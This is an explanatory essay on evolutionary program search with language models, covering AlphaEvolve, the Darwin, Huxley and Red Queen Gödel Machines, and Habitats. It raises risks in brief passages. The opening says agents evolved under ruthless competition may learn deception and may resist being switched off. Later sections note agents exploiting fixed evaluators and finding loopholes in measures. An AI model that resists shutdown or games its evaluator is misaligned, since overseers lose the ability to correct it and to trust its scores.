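Selecting for survival also influences what agents want. Clune warns that a world of ruthless competition might produce general AI sooner, but with the vices that help agents win, including violence and deception. He adds that some developers might use such a world anyway if they thought it was the fastest route. An agent that evolved to avoid being killed and to take resources from its neighbours may not accept being switched off.

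## Evolution in which language models write the variants

Nearly all the searches described so far changed their candidates at random and relied on selection to find the few changes that helped. Turing had hoped that an experimenter could instead trace a weakness to its cause and think of a mutation to fix it. Language models, which have learned from a vast amount of human code, can now often do this for programs. They can work out why a program is slow or wrong and propose a sensible edit, whereas a random change to its text usually stops it from running.

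An informed edit can also combine changes that help only when made together, which a blind search can fail to find. For example, the two mutations for a working memory each lowered an agent's score on their own. In a single edit, a language model can write both the code that records what the agent has seen and the code that consults that record.

Evolution through Large Models, an early system of this kind, used language models trained on code as mutation operators, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026). The system's designers included Lehman and Stanley, who had invented novelty search.

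### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

In 2023 Google DeepMind used the same idea to look for new mathematics. Its system, FunSearch, evolved one short function at a time. The company announced a much more flexible successor, AlphaEvolve, in May 2025. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, compare the two:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code that evolves | One Python function of up to 10 to 20 lines | A whole file of up to hundreds of lines, in any language |
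| Time to score a candidate | At most 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many chips at once |
| Language-model outputs needed | Millions | Thousands |
| Benefit from a stronger language model | None | Better results |
| Contents of the prompt | Earlier solutions | Earlier solutions, scores, instructions and background material |
| Scores per candidate | One | One or more |

To start a run, the user provides a program that works, however crudely, and marks the parts that may change. The user also writes an evaluation function that runs a candidate and returns its scores. AlphaEvolve then repeats these steps:

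1. Draw a parent program from the database, along with some other programs as inspiration.
2. Write a prompt that contains these programs, their scores and the user's instructions.
3. Have a language model propose an edit, as a list of passages to find and the text that should replace each one.
4. Apply the edit to the parent to make a child.
5. Run the evaluation function on the child.
6. Add the child to the database if it is promising.

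Novikov and colleagues illustrate the loop with a program that trains an image classifier. The prompt contains the parent program, which reached 86.2 per cent accuracy, and an earlier one that reached 79.6 per cent. In its reply, the model calls the network rather small and proposes more layers, a penalty on large weights to keep the bigger network from overfitting, and a training method that handles this penalty better. These changes complement each other, and a blind search would have to find them one by one by chance.

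Recombining programs by crossover often breaks both parents' designs, but a language model given several programs in its prompt can take an idea from one and rewrite it to fit another. To keep the ideas varied, the database uses either MAP-Elites or separate subpopulations called islands, according to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026).

A search that needs fewer candidates can give each one a far more demanding test. Novikov and colleagues say it is feasible to spend about 100 hours of computing on a single candidate, which comes to 100,000 hours for a thousand candidates but 100 million for a million. AlphaEvolve can also start with easy tests and run the harder ones only on candidates that pass. In 2025 it used Gemini 2.0 Flash to produce many suggestions quickly and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro to produce fewer but better ones.

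The user still chooses the genotype. For a geometry problem, AlphaEvolve can evolve the solution itself, a program that constructs the solution, or a program that searches for it. Novikov and colleagues found that the best choice depends on the problem. They suspect that programs that construct the solution work better when it is highly symmetric, because they can then be short, and that search programs work better when it is irregular.

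### What AlphaEvolve has found

AlphaEvolve's best-known result came from evolving a search program. Multiplying two 4 by 4 matrices by the school method takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers. Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49. AlphaEvolve evolved a program that uses gradients to search for better methods, and this program found one that takes 48 for matrices of complex numbers. The program included changes from 15 mutations.

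Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known construction on about 75 per cent of them and improved on it in about 20 per cent. For example, it set a record in eleven dimensions by arranging 593 spheres, without overlap, so that they all touched a central sphere of the same size.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that an evolved scheduling rule had recovered an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing resources for over a year. The system also made one of the central operations in training Gemini 23 per cent faster, which cut total training time by 1 per cent. AlphaEvolve uses Gemini models to write its mutations, so it slightly sped up the training of their successors.

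By May 2026, Google engineers were regularly using AlphaEvolve to design the company's next generation of AI chips. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) lists many other uses. The system improved a program that corrects DNA sequencing errors, which reduced errors in detecting genetic variants by 30 per cent. It also helped a neural network find workable solutions to over 88 per cent of electricity-grid problems, up from 14 per cent. Google began a private preview for cloud customers in December 2025 and made the system generally available in July 2026, according to the updated announcement by Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025). Another group's open-source system, *CodeEvolve* (2025), matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published figures on five of nine benchmarks.

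AlphaEvolve selects for whatever the user's evaluation function measures. The method applies to many kinds of problem, but each run produces a program for one job, so a better scheduling rule doesn't help solve a problem about spheres. People also have to decide what to measure, which can be the hardest part. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months discovering which constraints and scores would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

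### Agents that rewrite their own code

A program that improves programs could also improve itself. In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber described a theoretical system of this kind in *Goedel Machines*. A Gödel machine may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the change will be beneficial. Such proofs are practically impossible for most useful changes. Nobody can prove, for instance, that a programming agent will do better with a new search tool.

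In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proof with a test. Their system evolves coding agents, each made up of a language model and a surrounding program that gives the model its tools, instructions and working procedure. Only the surrounding program evolves. The first agent had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting files.

In each of 80 rounds, the system chooses a parent from an archive of agents. The parent examines records of its own attempts at benchmark tasks, proposes an improvement and makes that change to its own code. This comes close to what Turing had in mind, because the records show how an attempt failed, not just that it did. The child then takes the benchmark and joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores poorly. In the main experiment, 51 per cent of children met this condition.

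When the system chooses parents, an agent's chance of selection is roughly proportional to its score and inversely proportional to the number of working children it already has. An agent that solves 30 per cent of its tasks and has one child is therefore more likely to be chosen than an agent that solves 40 per cent and has four. Every agent in the archive keeps some chance of being chosen.

Zhang and colleagues used SWE-bench, a set of problems from real software projects, and Polyglot, a set of shorter exercises in several programming languages. They also tried versions of the system with parts removed.

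| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Complete system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always modifies the best scorer | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The starting agent makes every modification | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always modifies the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive made the largest difference. Without it, one bad modification handicapped everything that followed. Always choosing the best-scoring agent also did worse, as the work on deception would suggest. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents. Letting agents modify themselves also helped, because the improved agents wrote better modifications than the starting agent did.

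The changes were sensible engineering. For example, agents gained tools for viewing part of a file and replacing a single passage, and they began to make several attempts at a task and have a language model choose among them.

The Polyglot figures in the table come from only 50 tasks, and some of the measured gain came from selecting agents that suited those tasks or were lucky on them. On the full benchmark, the starting agent scored 14.2 per cent, almost the same as before. The best evolved agent scored 30.7 per cent, down from 38.0 but still more than twice the starting agent's score.

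Zhang and colleagues got mixed results when they tested whether the agents' gains transferred to other language models and benchmarks. When they replaced the language model in the best SWE-bench agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent scored 59.5 per cent, compared with 19.0 for the starting agent with the same model. The best Polyglot agent scored 36.8 per cent with that model, barely above the starting agent's 35.6. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, nearly as much as the agent evolved there. The agent evolved on Polyglot scored only 24.5 per cent on SWE-bench, compared with 20.0 for the starting agent.

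So some of the improvements work with other models and programming tasks, but all these tests measured success at programming, which was also the selection criterion. The evolved agent is better at using the abilities its language model already has. Zhang and colleagues would like future versions to rewrite the code that trains the model, which could add new abilities, but this would take far more computation.

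### Choosing parents by their descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine is built on the assumption that a better programmer is also better at producing improved versions of itself. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) tested this by comparing each agent's benchmark score in completed runs with the best score among its descendants. For the Darwin Gödel Machine and a similar system called SICA, the correlations were between 0.27 and 0.44, so an agent's own score accounted for less than a fifth of the variation in its descendants' best scores.

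A parent agent's benchmark score measures how well it solves its current tasks. Its descendants' performance also depends on whether its code is easy to extend and whether its tools help with editing that code. A quick fix may raise the score but make the next improvement harder. An agent might also reorganise its code in a way that brings no benefit until a grandchild builds on it.

Wang and colleagues therefore choose parents by the performance of their whole clade, a biologist's term for an ancestor and all its descendants. Dairy breeders similarly judge a bull by his daughters' milk. A clade's score is the total number of tasks its agents have passed, divided by the total they have attempted. Suppose agent A passed 6 of its 10 tasks, but its two children passed 3 of 10 each. Its clade has passed 12 of 30, or 40 per cent. Agent B passed 4 of 10, but its children passed 6 and 5, so its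 clade has passed 15 of 30, or 50 per cent. Selection by individual scores would rank A higher, but the Huxley-Gödel Machine ranks B higher.

The choice is also partly random, which gives agents with few results a fair chance. A new agent has no descendants, so at first the system has only the agent's own results. Wang and colleagues tested how well the clade measure correlated with the best descendant's performance, excluding the results most directly connected with that outcome. When they gave more weight to estimates based on more data, the correlations were 0.78 and 0.63 on the two benchmarks.

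The system also saves computation by testing agents on one task at a time. An agent that fails its first nine tasks need not take any more while a more promising agent waits. After 800 task attempts, the results were:

| System | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | Polyglot | Processor-hours, SWE-bench | Processor-hours, Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | 20.3% | – | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | 25.4% | did not finish | 572 |
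| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 27.1% | 1,231 | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 30.5% | 517 | 347 |

The saving in computation is more convincing than the higher scores. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's lead over the Darwin Gödel Machine is only two tasks out of 60. In a longer run on all 500 tasks of the same benchmark, it raised an agent's score from 53.2 to 61.4 per cent. That agent then solved 40.1 per cent of 207 unfamiliar tasks from a related benchmark, compared with 34.8 per cent for its original ancestor and 39.6 per cent for a leading agent that people had designed around the same language model. Its improvements therefore carried over to unfamiliar tasks, on which it did about as well as the human-designed agent.

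The new criterion solves one problem with using a score to guide evolution, because it can favour a poor agent whose descendants do well. It still judges those descendants by their benchmark scores, so if the benchmark rewards the wrong thing, the Huxley-Gödel Machine will select ancestors whose descendants are good at that.

### Evaluators that evolve

Coding benchmarks also have tests that a computer can run, but no such test shows whether a scientific paper is good. A language model can judge papers instead, but agents may learn to exploit its weaknesses if it never changes. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) lets the judges evolve too. The name refers to the biologist Leigh Van Valen's idea that each species has to keep adapting because its competitors do.

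The search runs in epochs. During each epoch, one fixed evaluator grades all the agents, so their scores are comparable. Meanwhile, the system evolves possible replacements for the evaluator and measures how well each agrees with a separate set of human judgements or other known answers. If one does better than the current evaluator, it takes over at the end of the epoch. The system then deletes all scores that depended on the old evaluator and regrades old agents only when it needs to.

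To keep an evaluator from winning on a few lucky results, the system compares cautious estimates of accuracy, using the fifth percentile of the plausible range. An evaluator that is right in 9 of 10 cases gets an estimate of about 64 per cent, while one that is right in 80 of 100 gets about 73 per cent and wins, despite its lower raw score.

Hillis also evolved the tests for his sorting networks, but he selected for tests that the networks failed. Here the evaluators are selected mainly for agreeing with known answers, which stops agents and evaluators from drifting together towards work that only those evaluators rate highly. The known answers can also limit how good an evaluator becomes.

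Iacob and colleagues compared their Red Queen system with a version of the Huxley-Gödel Machine whose evaluators never changed. Both used an extension from *Hyperagents* (2026) that works outside programming and lets agents rewrite their own procedure for self-improvement. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, the Red Queen system evolved a code reviewer alongside the programming agent and used its verdicts as well as the ordinary tests. The resulting agent solved 82.1 per cent of tasks it had not seen during the search, compared with 75.0 for the fixed version. Its language model, GPT-6 Astra, ran at its lowest reasoning effort. In a simple standard agent, the same model solved 68.8 per cent at that setting and 83.0 per cent at high effort, so evolution improved the result about as much as raising the reasoning effort did. The two gains partly add up, since the evolved agent reached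 85.7 per cent at high effort.

In scientific writing, there was no benchmark for papers, only past decisions to accept or reject them. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted an average of 40.5 per cent of papers from the best evolved writer, compared with 21.8 per cent from the fixed version. The strictest reviewer accepted 5 per cent of the evolved writer's papers and the most lenient accepted 86 per cent. All four accepted more papers from the evolved writer than from the fixed one, including reviewers that the search had not used, so the evolved writer had not simply learned what one reviewer would accept. But no human reviewed the papers, and the writer may have learned what AI reviewers in general would accept.

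The earlier reviewers also accepted AI-written papers more often than human-written ones, in one case at 1.4 to 1.9 times the rate. Iacob and colleagues saved the AI-written papers that a displaced reviewer had accepted, and rewarded new reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted about 30 per cent of papers from each source. Iacob and colleagues describe this as correcting a bias, but nobody checked whether the two sets of papers were equally good, and equal rates are fair only if they were.

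For mathematical proofs, the system evolved a prover and a grader that agreed with human graders better than the alternatives did. The prover averaged 4.33 points out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a system that people had designed for olympiad problems. Without the evolved grader on the scoring panel, the prover averaged 4.03 and the human-designed system 4.08. The human-designed system also earned full marks more often, on 55 per cent of its proofs compared with 48. Evolving the grader helped the search find nearly complete proofs, but it did not increase the number of complete ones.

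In each case, the search selected for success under the current evaluator, which was itself chosen using the known answers. Iacob and colleagues ran separate searches for programming, papers and proofs, so they showed that the method works in several fields but did not produce one agent that had improved in all of them.

### Objectives that evolve

People still set the task for each of these systems. *Habitats* (Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama, November 2026) evolved the objectives themselves, in the form of reward programs that give points for some kind of behaviour. Each member of the population pairs a reward program with a policy, a controller that the system trains, rather than evolves, to earn those points.

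In each generation, the system scores every policy under every reward. An objective survives if its own policy earns more from it than any other policy in the population does, and more than random behaviour would. Here is an invented example with three objectives for a simulated animal:

| Policy | Reward for running | Reward for jumping | Reward for crawling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to run | 9 | 2 | 7 |
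| Trained to jump | 3 | 8 | 1 |
| Trained to crawl | 6 | 3 | 5 |

Running and jumping survive, but crawling does not, because the runner scores 7 points on the crawling reward and the crawler scores only 5. The rule removes objectives that the policies cannot learn in the available time, and objectives for which an existing skill is already good enough.

One language model, the Planner, reads the whole table of scores, chooses which objectives should have offspring and describes what each new objective should reward. A second, the Mutator, writes the reward programs. Bolouri and colleagues tested the system on three simulated bodies and in a sandbox where agents draw, play and discard cards. When the Planner specified a "High-Speed Coordinated Backward Gallop", a simulated cheetah learned to run smoothly backwards. In the card sandbox, early objectives rewarded placing cards in ascending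 order, and later ones combined spacing, prime numbers and divisibility.

The Planner mainly increased variety. The full system scored 0.38 on a measure of how differently the final policies performed across the objectives. The score was 0.22 when each surviving objective had a mutated child, and 0.16 when the language model wrote new objectives without seeing the old ones. But each method has its own objectives, so these scores do not compare behaviour on a common scale.

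A better comparison used ten card tasks that Bolouri and colleagues had chosen before evolution began. They took 15 evolved policies and trained a controller to switch between them. After 10,000 practice games, this combination had a win rate of 62 per cent against policies trained from scratch on each task for 20,000 games. Policies from the two simpler methods had win rates of 53 and 47 per cent. The evolved skills were therefore useful for goals that had not been used to select them. But the comparison leaves out the computation that evolution needed, and all ten tasks used the same cards and nine actions.

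Clune's AI-generating algorithm would need a source of new challenges like this one. But the survival rule requires only that an objective be learnable and different from the others, so it does not favour a skill that leads towards general intelligence over another card game. Habitats has produced many card games. Any direction comes from the Planner's language model, which was trained on text that reflects what people find interesting. The variety score in the card sandbox was 62 per cent higher with Gemini 4 Argon than with Gemini 3.5 Flash, a weaker model.

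### Automatic checking and AI research

These methods may succeed because a computer can check the results. Language models make many mistakes, but a wrong matrix method fails when the computer runs it, so only the good suggestions survive. Novikov and colleagues call automatic scoring both a key advantage of AlphaEvolve and a limitation, because it excludes tasks that need manual experiments. The results fit this explanation, with the firmest gains in mathematics, chip design and programming, and the most doubtful in writing papers, where other models did the judging. Even AlphaEvolve's successes in genetics and electricity came from improving programs that a computer could score.

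Success also depends on good proposals, as well as on automatic checking, and language models make better proposals because they were trained on human work. *AutoML-Zero* had a fast automatic score too, but its random edits got no further than small neural networks. FunSearch needed about a thousand times as many outputs from its language model as AlphaEvolve, whose proposals are better.

On another view, the limitation to checkable tasks matters less than it seems, because AI research is itself largely checkable. A computer can measure how quickly a model trains or how well it predicts text. An agent that got better at such research could produce language models that are better at almost everything, including the next round of research.

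Parts of this loop already exist. AlphaEvolve has sped up the training of Gemini, and both AlphaEvolve and Habitats work better with stronger models. Agents can also do small pieces of research from start to finish. In another of Iacob and colleagues' experiments, agents wrote reward functions for training a four-legged robot. The search scored these functions on walking and made the walking task harder over time. In all five runs, the best agent could then write a reward that taught the robot to jump, compared with three of five runs when the walking task stayed the same.

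The size of the effect is harder to judge. Cutting training time by 1 per cent is valuable to Google, but it would take about 110 such savings to match the recent threefold yearly improvement from algorithmic progress. The 1 per cent figure comes from 2025, and today's models are far stronger. A more basic doubt is that Wang and colleagues found a weak correlation between programming skill and the quality of an agent's descendants. If even that link is weak, skill at speeding up existing code may not bring skill at inventing a new kind of model. None of the agent-evolving systems here has yet changed the weights of its own language model, so their generality still comes from ordinary training.

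An experimenter who evolved AI researchers would also need to score the models they produce. She could use training speed or text prediction, which are easy to measure but are only proxies, or she could try to measure general intelligence, which raises the same difficulties as before. But two of the five requirements for such a measure have become much easier to meet. The measure no longer has to separate very weak agents, because the search starts from a capable language model. It also doesn't have to be quick enough to run on a million candidates, since the Darwin Gödel Machine made its gains with 80. The earlier estimate for a test on paid freelance work was 40 hours of human judging per candidate, so 80 agents would take less than two working years. The measure would still have to cover unfamiliar tasks and be hard to satisfy without intelligence. More inventive variants make that last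 requirement harder to meet, because a language model that can find clever solutions can also find loopholes in the measure.
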